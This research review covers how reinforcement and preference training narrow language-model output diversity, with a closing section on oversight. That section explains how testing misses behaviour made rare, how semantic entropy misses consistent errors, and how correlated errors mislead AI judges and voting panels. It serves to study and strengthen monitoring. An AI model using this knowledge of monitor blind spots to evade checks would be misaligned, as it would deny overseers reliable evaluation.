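The score may also be a poor guide to changes in entropy. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, compared it with the actual change in entropy in three models and found correlations of 0.05 or less. One weakness is that the score compares each token with the whole batch, while a token's effect depends on its own context. A token is a likely choice if its probability is above e^(−H), where H is the entropy at that point. A token with a probability of 0.3 is therefore likely when H is 2 and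 the threshold is 0.14, but unlikely when H is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.90.

Hao and colleagues estimate each token's effect on entropy from that token's own context, which raised the correlation to about 0.4. Their method, STEER, gives less weight to tokens with a large estimated effect, and they report that it beat earlier methods on mathematics and coding tests. They also found that a popular alternative, giving larger advantages to tokens at uncertain points, can speed up a collapse that has already begun because it magnifies changes in entropy in either direction.

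### Giving rare right answers more credit

Other methods change how much reward each right answer gets. Lochab and colleagues observe that RLVR's objective is the total probability of right answers, so in the sea-mammal example, a model that always says "dolphin" scores the same as one that says "dolphin" and "whale" equally often. Their method, UCPO, penalizes uneven probabilities among right answers. It keeps the total credit the same but moves some of it from common right answers to rare ones.

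Spreading probability evenly across right answers is provably the safest choice if some of them might later stop working. If "dolphin" became unacceptable, the model with an even spread would still be right half the time. UCPO raised Pass@64 on AIME 2024 by up to 10 percentage points, or three problems. It also made the equations in correct solutions up to 45 per cent more diverse, which is more direct evidence of variety. But UCPO can only move credit among right answers that the model still samples, so it is better at preventing a loss of diversity than at reversing one.

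Another method, the unlikeliness reward, gives more weight to right answers that the model was unlikely to produce and less to those it was likely to produce. In *Back to Basics*, Li and colleagues introduce a similar method, ProGRPO, which subtracts a multiple of the model's confidence from each answer's advantage. It measures confidence on the roughly 20 per cent of tokens where the model was least certain. The adjustment also applies to wrong answers, so confident mistakes get larger penalties than less confident ones. Both changes should raise entropy.

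| Model | Base model, Pass@1 and Pass@32 | GRPO, Pass@1 and Pass@32 | ProGRPO, Pass@1 and Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.6, 57.1 | 37.6, 54.7 | 43.3, 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.2, 62.9 | 47.9, 63.1 | 52.7, 72.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 46.3, 77.3 | 49.4, 76.1 | 58.3, 78.3 |

GRPO shows the pattern that Yue and colleagues described, with a large gain at one attempt and almost none at 32. ProGRPO improved both scores for all three models, but its Pass@32 for the distilled model was only one point above the starting model's. The largest gains again came from small tests. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 16 of 30 problems within 32 attempts after ProGRPO, compared with 8 after GRPO and 9 before training. A base model's score is often still rising at 32 attempts, so these averages don't show whether it would catch up with more attempts.

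In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the variety lost during reinforcement learning to the squeezing effect, and try to restore it between stages of training. They fine-tune the model on a sample of its own earlier answers, favouring those it had given low probability. This makes those answers more likely, including wrong ones, which the next stage can penalise again. On a mathematics test called BRUMO, a small Qwen model's Pass@128 was 63.3 per cent, 10 points higher than with GRPO, which is a difference of three problems out of 30 (19 versus 16). The improvement doesn't show that squeezing caused the original loss, because training on unlikely answers should restore variety whatever reduced it.

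A more direct approach is to make Pass@k the training objective. If p is a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, Pass@k is 1 − (1−p)^k. By the chain rule, its gradient is the ordinary gradient of p multiplied by

k(1−p)^(k−1).

For k = 8, this weight is 5.6 when the model solves the problem 5 per cent of the time, 0.06 at 50 per cent and less than one millionth at 90 per cent. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems and almost ignores those the model usually solves. Developers can apply this weighting by reshaping the advantages, as in the work on Pass@k policy gradients that *Learning to Correct* (2026) cites.

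This objective gives every right answer to a problem the same weight, so it doesn't favour "whale" over "dolphin". It preserves variety within a problem only by weakening the updates before one answer completely replaces the others. It can't help with a problem that the model never solves, because the gradient of p still has to come from sampled answers.

### When higher entropy is only noise

Restoring a model's entropy doesn't necessarily restore the solutions it lost in training. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model's Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

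An entropy bonus has a similar weakness, because it rewards spreading probability over any tokens, including wrong ones. Suppose a model assigns probability 1 to every token in a 1,000-token solution. If training moves 1 per cent of the probability at each position to random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, average entropy rises from 0 to 0.17. The model would then write the solution without a random token only about once in 23,000 attempts.

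Suppose instead that the model starts with one of two valid approaches, each equally likely, and that this choice determines every later token. Average entropy rises by 0.0007, because only one token in 1,000 is uncertain. The random tokens raise entropy nearly 250 times as much, but only the choice between approaches adds another way to solve the problem.

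## What happens to the range of views and styles a model expresses?

A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, so lost variety matters there mainly if the model solves fewer problems as a result. On questions of taste or values, users may need the variety itself. Models trained towards one side of a disagreement come to favour that side by default and can also get worse at taking the other side on request. It is harder to tell how much of the sameness in finished models is a fault, because the best-known study of it didn't compare their answers with human ones.

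### Three ways to serve people who disagree

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims for a model whose users hold different views. Suppose someone asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open, and 60 per cent of people would plan it in detail.

- **Overton pluralism** means presenting all the reasonable views together, so the answer makes the case for planning and the case for flexibility. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable.
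- **Steerable pluralism** means adopting a particular view when the user or the situation calls for it.
- **Distributional pluralism** means matching the spread of views in a population, so the model recommends planning in 60 per cent of its answers.

Diversity scores that compare repeated answers to one prompt mainly measure distributional pluralism. A model could give the same answer 16 times and score zero for diversity, even if that answer covered all the reasonable views. A steerable model can also have a single default answer, as long as it changes that answer when asked.

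Preference training may encourage balanced answers if people like them, though Sorensen and colleagues say this needs more study. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar view that longer answers typically include a few perspectives already. Developers can also train for balance directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train one small model to present several views by itself. An earlier system combined a general model with several models that represented particular communities, and used another model to merge their answers.

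### Losing the ability to take the other side

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested how one-sided training affects steerability. They distinguish a model's default view, which it takes when the prompt specifies none, from its ability to take a view that the prompt describes. A narrow default can be harmless, for example if an assistant suggests a recipe with animal products but changes it on learning that the user is vegan.

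Dierking and colleagues took their questions from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions with two possible answers each. The two answers express opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as collectivism versus individualism, or comfort with uncertainty versus a wish for structure. For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each end, which made 12 runs per model. They trained on 1,417 multiple-choice questions and tested on the other 1,536, which included every question about work or family.

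A model counted as steerable on a question only if it took each side when instructed to. In a separate recognition test, the model was given a description of a view and had to pick which of the two answers expressed it. To pass, it had to be right for both views. The table gives average results for Llama-3.1 on the test questions.

| | Before training | After one-sided fine-tuning | After further training on recognition |
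|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default (%) | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| Follows instructions to take either side (%) | 88 | 0.9 | 95 |
| Recognises both views (%) | 76 | 11 | 94 |

The results were almost the same on work and family questions, so the models had learned to favour a value and had not just memorised answers to familiar topics.

Although Dierking and colleagues call this supervised fine-tuning, the loss for Llama-3.1 contains a negative signal. It compares the two offered answers and minimises

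−log σ( log π(trained answer) − log π(opposing answer) ),

which is a preference loss without a reference model. Gemma-4 had the same loss. GPT-4.1 mini had ordinary fine-tuning, which only rewards the trained answer, and its steerability fell too. An explicit penalty on the opposing view is therefore not necessary for the loss of steerability.

The models had probably not forgotten the opposing views. Random guessing would identify both views correctly on about a quarter of the questions, so the trained models' score of 11 per cent suggests that they often picked the favoured answer regardless of the question. A small number of updates on recognition questions restored both abilities and left the default mostly in place. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, though, which may have made this recovery easier.

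Written answers also showed a loss, but a milder one. An AI judge rated them from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested view. When asked to argue for the side that training opposed, Llama-3.1 scored 6.28 before fine-tuning and 5.12 afterwards. The fine-tuned model could still argue for that side in its own words, even though it almost never chose that side's answer from a list.

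### Training length and reward pressure

Dierking and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama-3.1 with RLHF, using KL penalties of different strengths. With DPO, the model almost always took the trained side by default, whatever the penalty strength. But steerability stayed above 80 per cent with a strong penalty (β = 2) and fell below 25 per cent with a weak one (β = 0.05). With a strong penalty, a developer can therefore give a model a firm default and keep most of its steerability.

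The effect of RLHF on steerability depends on the test. On multiple-choice questions, steerability fell as training went on, and it fell faster when the KL penalty was weaker. In written answers, training length mattered more than the penalty. Average steerability was 6.28 before training, about 6.0 to 6.2 after 48 updates, and 4.3 to 5.5 at the end. It fell less with the much weaker penalty, ending at 5.38 with β = 0.001 and 4.31 with β = 0.1. These scores exclude answers the judge considered malformed, about a third of the total at both settings.

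To imitate a divided public, the researchers reversed some of the preference labels used for RLHF. With the weakest KL penalty, the model chose the trained side by default on 92 per cent of questions when no labels were reversed, 93 per cent when a quarter were reversed, and 70 per cent when 45 per cent were reversed. Reversing a quarter of the labels had no visible effect on the default, which fits the theoretical result that a weak KL penalty (a small β) turns a majority preference into a near certainty.

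The losses were smaller on political survey questions, where the two sides were the majority views of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. Fine-tuning reduced steerability from 46 to 31 per cent, while recognition rose from 13 to 33 per cent, so the two abilities don't always decline together. All these experiments trained a model on a single value. Commercial training mixes many aims, which could make the loss of steerability smaller or harder to notice.

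### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar finished models' answers to the same request are. They chose 100 of 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and sampled 50 answers to each from every model. Their main results cover 25 models. In 79 per cent of cases, the average embedding similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8.

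Different models also produced similar outputs, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe a phone case, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

It is hard to say how much of this similarity reflects repeated ideas, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. Jiang and colleagues' reference point of 0.1 to 0.2 doesn't account for this, since it is the similarity of answers to unrelated requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examines pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was between 0.70 and 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8.

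Ordinary pairs still scored higher. When Jiang and colleagues used min-p, a sampling method meant to add variety, 61 per cent of pairs had similarity scores above 0.8. The comparison suggests that models repeat ideas, but less than the raw scores imply.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers seemed to form two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues classified the metaphors in answers from 43 of the original models and found that 90 per cent used a river and only 3 per cent used weaving. The answers were therefore concentrated on one metaphor, with many rare alternatives. Time was also an unusually narrow topic, since each of 15 newer models tested on 12 topics gave its most similar answers about time.

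People might also compare time to a river, which is one of the oldest metaphors for it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the models give a narrower range of answers than people do or have learned a common human habit.

Prompting recovered some of the variety, as with verbalized sampling. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for startling imagery or told the model to avoid the obvious metaphor, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, but this increase was not statistically significant.

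Human ratings collected by Jiang and colleagues suggest one way that training could reduce diversity, though they don't identify a cause. They collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with reward models' scores. Agreement was weaker for answers that people rated about equally good and for answers they disagreed about. If a reward model scores two equally good answers differently, training can treat one of them as a mistake. Some of the weaker agreement is unavoidable, though, because correlations tend to shrink when the items differ little in quality.

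### When people write with AI

If many people take ideas from similar models, their work could become more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) tested this with 293 people who each wrote an eight-sentence story. One group worked alone, a second could request one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five.

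Readers rated the stories as 5.4 per cent more novel when writers had access to one idea and 8.1 per cent more novel with up to five. Each story was also more similar to the rest of its group, by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with up to five, on a scale from 0 to 100. These increases were statistically clear but small in absolute terms. They equal 10.7 and 8.9 per cent of the range of scores among people who wrote alone, which was only 8.1 points wide.

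*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pools six experiments with 1,017 participants. Ideas produced with AI were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse (95 per cent confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33). The direction is consistent, but six experiments are too few to show which tasks or tools reduce diversity most.

The way people get ideas from AI may affect the range of those ideas as much as the model does. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, everyone with the same story topic got ideas generated from the same prompt. For *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), Wan and Kalman had GPT-4o write 300 plots in the voices of ten invented people, such as a comedy-loving technology enthusiast from the Caribbean. Plots from different voices had an average similarity of 82.9, compared with 91.0 for plots that GPT-4 wrote from the original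 prompt.

Participants then wrote 97 stories with or without these plots, and access to the plots caused no significant loss of diversity. Because Wan and Kalman changed the ideas on purpose, their result doesn't contradict the original one. Their sample was also a third the size, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Doshi and Hauser found. Neither experiment compared a base model with its trained version, so neither shows how much of the convergence comes from post-training.

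### Separating variety from closeness to the reference model

One remedy changes the KL penalty. The penalty combines two quantities:

KL(π, π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π).

H(π) is the policy's entropy. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, −Σ π log π_ref, which is high when the policy gives answers to which the reference model assigns low probability. Ordinary RLHF multiplies both by β, so lowering β to let the policy move further from the reference model also weakens the reward for variety.

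Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the entropy its own weight, α. Their method, soft preference learning, maximises

Σ π(y) R(y) + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref),

and the best policy is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp( R(y)/α ).

Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer one of two answers and the reference model assigns both the same probability. With α and β both at 0.1, as in ordinary training, the majority answer becomes about a million times as likely as the other. Raising α to 0.2 reduces the ratio to about 1,000 to 1, and raising it to 1 reduces the ratio to 4 to 1, which matches the split among people.

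But a higher α also weakens the influence of the reference model, whose probabilities are raised to the power β/α. At α = 1 and β = 0.1, a nonsensical answer that the reference model made ten billion times less likely than a sensible one would be only ten times less likely, before accounting for any difference in reward. Similarly, Xiao and colleagues got gibberish when they removed the reference model's influence. Slocum and colleagues found that values of α between β and 1 worked best.

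They also offer a version of DPO, which minimises

−log σ( α log[π(chosen)/π(rejected)] − β log[π_ref(chosen)/π_ref(rejected)] ).

With a larger α, a smaller gap between the answers is enough to make the loss small, so training stops lowering the rejected answer's probability sooner. But the loss still depends only on the gap, so likelihood displacement can still occur.

With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, soft preference learning balanced quality and diversity better than raising the sampling temperature after DPO. This was true for every pairing of three quality measures with three diversity measures. For one of the diversity measures, an AI judge rated how much the answers disagreed, which reflects the range of views more closely than varied wording does. Soft preference learning also helped on hard mathematics problems when the model had many attempts, but ordinary DPO did better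 on easier ones.

### Rejecting answers for being common

Another remedy keeps the DPO loss but changes which answers it compares. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) sample many answers to a prompt and score each with a reward model. The chosen answer is the most unusual of the high-scoring answers, and the rejected answer is the most typical of the low-scoring ones. They measure how unusual an answer is by its probability under the model, the rarity of its words, or another model's judgment.

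When the measure is probability, this pairing rewards unlikely answers and penalises likely ones, and both updates tend to raise entropy. In ordinary preference pairs, by contrast, the rewarded and penalised answers can each be likely or unlikely.

In one test, Lanchantin and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to invent people, each with a first name, birthplace and job. Before training, it chose the name Astrid more than 10 per cent of the time. Every answer in the correct format earned the same reward, so the method often rejected a valid answer only because it was common. The table covers versions that generated new training pairs as they learned. It shows the number of different names, birthplaces and jobs as a share of valid answers, averaged over the three categories.

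| Training | Different values (%) | Answers in the correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 | 45.5 |
| DPO | 8.5 | 99.99 |
| Diverse preference optimisation | 54.1 | 99.8 |

The untrained model's score somewhat overstates its diversity, because it produced fewer than half as many valid answers as the trained models and a smaller set contains fewer repeats. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two trained models.

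On a story-planning task, one setting of the method produced 75 per cent more keyword variety than DPO, with a reward score 6 per cent lower. These tests measured names and words, so they don't show whether the method would preserve political or moral views.

Other methods combine quality and diversity in a single reward. Dierking and colleagues cite work that reinforces both together, and Lanchantin and colleagues cite a music generator trained with an added reward for diversity. Adding the two scores can reward a nonsensical answer for being unlike the rest, whereas multiplying them gives no reward to an answer with zero quality.

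### Setting the mix of views directly

Rewarding difference doesn't tell a model which differences matter. Dierking and colleagues instead let the developer specify what share of answers should express each view, and add a penalty on the KL divergence between the model's actual mix and this target. If λ is the weight on the new penalty, the best share for view s is

p*(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(β/(β+λ)) × q(s)^(λ/(β+λ)),

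where p_RLHF is the share under ordinary RLHF and q is the target. Suppose ordinary training would give two views 99 and 1 per cent, and the target is an even split. With λ equal to β, the shares become 91 and 9 per cent. With λ nine times as large, they become 61 and 39. Within each view, the relative probabilities of different answers stay as RLHF would set them, so the method doesn't add variety in style.

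An AI judge rates the views in sampled answers, and training compares the mix across all relevant prompts with the target. The model can answer any one question consistently while expressing different views across many questions. In two preliminary tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this method moved the mix of views on one cultural dimension closer to its target, while ordinary rewards pushed the mix on another dimension to one side. Dierking and colleagues leave open whether the method also preserves steerability.

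### When agreement is the aim

Developers intend much of the narrowing. If 30 per cent of people believed that sharks were mammals, a model that matched the population would get that question wrong 30 per cent of the time. A medical assistant shouldn't recommend a different dose each time a patient asks the same question, and a model that refuses to help with a crime should refuse however the user words the request.

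Even disagreement about preferences may be partly error. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time in the preference dataset they used, and that researchers attribute much of this to random noise. Where disagreement is noise, favouring the majority cancels out individual mistakes. Developers could check by asking the same people again. If individuals often change their answers, favouring the majority loses little, but if the same groups keep giving opposite answers, a model that expresses only the majority view omits a real position.

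The right test also depends on the kind of question. For facts, a developer can measure diversity among correct answers alone, as Karouzos and colleagues did for tasks whose answers software can check. For values, a developer can compare how often the model expresses its most common view with the share of the relevant population that holds it, and then ask the model to argue for another reasonable view. Users still have a choice if a one-sided default changes on request. If the model keeps returning to its default, or defends the other view badly, it has lost some steerability.

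Recognition tests can help distinguish refusal from lost ability. A model that declines to write a threat but can pick one out of a list still has the relevant knowledge. Dierking and colleagues found that refusal explained only a small share of steering failures in their experiments, which used everyday decisions with no harmful option. Failing a recognition test is harder to interpret than passing one, because a model may default to its usual answer, so developers also need to test its written answers.

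None of these tests can determine which views are reasonable enough to include. With the method that sets the mix directly, the developer decides which views to include and what share each should get.

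## Does lower diversity make models harder or easier to oversee?

Developers oversee a language model by testing it before release and checking its answers in use, increasingly with the help of other models. Lower diversity makes it easier to learn a model's usual behaviour from a few samples. It also weakens checks that look for disagreement among a model's answers to the same question, because a model with low diversity can repeat a mistake as consistently as a right answer.

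### Usual behaviour and rare behaviour

Suppose a tester draws five answers to find out which of two replies a model usually gives. If the model gives its usual reply 95 per cent of the time, that reply will be the more common one in 99.9 per cent of such sets of five. If it gives its usual reply only 55 per cent of the time, this falls to 59 per cent. A model with less diverse outputs therefore needs fewer samples to test, and its next answer is easier to predict.

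Behaviour that penalties have made rare is much harder to find. If a behaviour has probability p, the chance that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)^n. To see it at least once with 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs

n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

That is about 300 samples for a behaviour that occurs once in 100 answers, and 30,000 for one that occurs once in 10,000.

If training reduces a harmful behaviour from 1 per cent of conversations to 0.01 per cent, users are much safer, because it will turn up about 100 times in a million conversations instead of 10,000. But a test with 1,000 samples, which would almost certainly have caught the behaviour before training, will now miss it about 90 per cent of the time. Evaluators therefore can't tell from a clean result whether training removed the behaviour or only made it rare.

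On-policy penalties tend to leave a small chance of the penalised behaviour. Their average effect on the model shrinks as the behaviour becomes rarer, so training largely stops suppressing it at about the point where testers stop seeing it.

An average rate also doesn't show how the risk is spread across prompts. A rate of one in 10,000 could mean that every prompt carries the same risk, or that one prompt in 5,000 triggers the behaviour half the time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied each prompt's probability of producing an unwanted behaviour and found that the highest probability in a set of prompts grows predictably with the size of the set. This let them forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

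Testers may also want examples of a rare behaviour, to learn what it looks like and when it occurs. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of producing realistic examples efficiently. No earlier training method beat the simple baseline of sampling until there are enough genuine examples and then fine-tuning the model on them. Even this baseline requires a lot of sampling for very rare behaviours, since collecting 100 examples at a rate of one in 10,000 takes about a million samples.

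### Checks that rely on disagreement

Majority voting works best when wrong answers differ from one another. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives an example equivalent to drawing nine answers at random from a pool of 8 right and 12 wrong, then taking a vote. The vote is right 97.8 per cent of the time if the wrong answers are all different, but only 20.5 per cent of the time if they are all the same. The model's accuracy is 40 per cent in both cases, so an accuracy score wouldn't reveal the difference.

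Voting does harm when the most common answer is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested whether a few samples could predict which problems voting would harm, and found that neither agreement among the samples nor token entropy reliably predicted this.

Another check treats disagreement among a model's answers as a sign of uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues published the best-known version, semantic entropy, in *Nature* in 2024. It samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning even if their wording differs, and computes the entropy of the groups' shares. If ten answers split into groups of five, three and two, the entropy is 1.03 (using natural logarithms), which suggests that the model is unsure. If all ten agree, the entropy is zero. The method therefore can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

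### Agreement after post-training

In base models, agreement among sampled answers is a good guide to accuracy. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers per question and compared the share that gave the most common answer with how often that answer was right. The two nearly matched for base models that answered directly. When 70 per cent of the samples agreed, for example, the shared answer was right about 70 per cent of the time. Researchers call such a model calibrated. Many post-trained models were overconfident, meaning that their most common answer was right less often than the level of agreement suggested.

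Nakkiran and colleagues trace the difference to the training loss. Suppose a model faces many similar questions with two possible answers, and the answer it rates more likely is right 60 per cent of the time. Under the pretraining loss, the average loss is 0.70 if the model gives that answer a probability of 0.7 and 0.67 if it gives it 0.6, so pretraining corrects the overconfidence. A reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones encourages overconfidence. The average reward is 0.52 at a probability of 0.6, 0.54 at 0.7 and 0.60 at 1, so always giving the likelier answer maximises the reward.

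Of three versions of Mistral-7B, the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised fine-tuned models were better calibrated. This fits the explanation, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. But it doesn't show that penalties in particular are the cause. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones have the same optimum in the example, so either could produce an overconfident model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which also encourages confident guessing.

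Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each question in a set about popular misconceptions. The table gives the share of questions on which all ten agreed, meaning they fell into one group.

| Model | All ten answers agree (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, after post-training | 28.5 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 1.5 |
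| Mistral-7B, after DPO as well | 4.0 |
| Tülu 3, after DPO and RLVR | 0.5 |

Semantic entropy is zero on all such questions, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Token entropy did slightly better than chance. Liu concludes that DPO causes the collapse, but the Tülu model also went through DPO and hardly collapsed, so the details of the training must matter more than the choice of DPO. The large rise in the Qwen model was measured across its whole post-training, so it doesn't show which stage caused it either.

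Some of this agreement is desirable, since a model that knows an answer should give it every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples from errors that varied. In Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer as size increased, but repeated errors did not.

Each detection method's score is the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on varying errors and 0.46 on repeated ones. The low score follows almost directly from the definition of repeated errors, which are those on which the samples agree. A classifier that used the model's internal activity scored 0.79 on repeated errors, and 0.87 when it also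 used a second model's internal activity.

Reasoning before answering can make a model's errors more alike even when its weights stay the same. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. On a set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the 32-billion-parameter model matched 49 per cent of the time with reasoning and 30 per cent without. Reasoning raised the match rate in all ten comparisons across models and benchmarks.

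This damaged voting less than one might expect, because reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which most samples were wrong, from 37 to 14 per cent on average. That left fewer cases where the spread of wrong answers mattered. Agreement also remained a good warning signal. On the same mathematics problems, it scored 0.92 for the smaller model with reasoning and 0.95 without, where 0.5 is chance.

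### A penalty that makes mistakes easier to spot

Developers can train a model so that its wrong answers differ from one another. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary RLVR gives every wrong answer a reward of zero, whether or not the wrong answers match. Their method adds a second reward, equal to the share of the other sampled answers that agree with an answer if it is right, or disagree with it if it is wrong.

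If three of eight answers are right, each agrees with two of the other seven and earns an extra 0.29. Each of the five wrong answers earns an extra 0.43 if they are identical, or 1 if they all differ. The extra reward is therefore larger when the mistakes differ, and on its own it could reward a model for giving many different wrong answers. Yu and colleagues keep the ordinary reward for right answers and give the extra reward a low weight at first, raising it during training.

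In this experiment, a penalty on common mistakes made a Llama model easier to check, because its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. The average gap between the two on four sets of questions was 0.17 before training, 0.19 after ordinary RLVR and 0.11 with the penalty. Confidence here is exp(−H), where H is the semantic entropy. However, the model was less accurate with the penalty than under ordinary RLVR, scoring 27 per cent instead of 31 per cent on the kind of questions used in training.

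### Different models, same mistakes

A model can catch another model's mistakes only if it doesn't share them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

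Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People who get a question wrong probably also agree more often than chance. The comparison shows that models share mistakes, but not that they share more of them than a group of human experts would.

Shared mistakes distort grading because a model that judges another without an answer key tends to mark an answer right if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company or family. The judges understated the accuracy of stronger models because they mistakenly marked some right answers wrong.

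Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges favour similar models in general, not just relatives. They measured similarity by

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. The measure is zero for unrelated models and rises as their mistakes overlap. Across nine judges, its average correlation with the scores they gave was 0.84. Some of that reflects real quality, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

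In one case, a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters ranked two models in the wrong order. It rated a small Qwen model as right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model 67 per cent, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model's real accuracy was 41 per cent and the Llama model's was 51 per cent.

Similarity also limits how much one model can gain from training on another's labels. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, and the larger models improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes before training.

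### What ten judges are worth

Developers often ask several judges to vote, on the assumption that they err independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Their main panel of ten had a correlation of 0.21, so it carried about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. The table gives results for other panels on 400 pairs of responses.

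| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy (%) | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3 |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0 |
| All six and the small open models | 11 | 78 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5 |

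The three strongest judge models came from different companies, yet together they were equivalent to little more than one independent judge. They were still the most accurate panel. Adding weaker models nearly tripled the effective number of independent judges but slightly lowered the accuracy of the vote, so independence is useful only if the extra judges are accurate enough.

Adding models helps even less on some tasks. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models gave rough estimates of quantities. If 15 models had independent biases, averaging their estimates would cut the bias by a factor of about 3.9, but in one dataset averaging didn't reduce it at all.

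Tan and colleagues found the opposite. When a Qwen model gave the same wrong answer to a question in every sample, a larger Llama model also gave that answer in every sample for only 9.6 per cent of these questions. Their test was stricter, since it counted an error as shared only if both models made it every time, and it used open-ended questions with no list of tempting wrong options. A second model can therefore still catch many errors that repeated sampling misses.

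### Penalties or shared data?

Training can increase the share of mistakes that models have in common without causing any new ones. Suppose two models each get 25 questions wrong, 5 of them the same for both models. If training corrects 15 of the mistakes unique to each model, each has 10 mistakes left, and the shared portion has grown from 20 to 50 per cent. Any training that removes errors could produce this pattern, whether it uses penalties, rewards or better data. Mistakes in the answer key would also increase the shared portion, since accurate models are all marked wrong on a question whose official answer is wrong.

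In the most direct test of the training method, Hossain and colleagues trained three small models as judges with GRPO, which penalises wrong answers. They found no harm, as the correlation between the judges' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. The training raised the judges' accuracy by less than a percentage point, so a longer run might change the correlation more, in either direction.

Goel and colleagues found some evidence that post-training makes models more alike. On their similarity measure, the base version of Falcon3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.04 with a Llama model and 0.02 with a Mistral model. The instruction-tuned versions scored 0.17 and 0.16. The researchers suspect this is because developers used similar instruction data. Similar data would make the models alike even if training never penalised any output.

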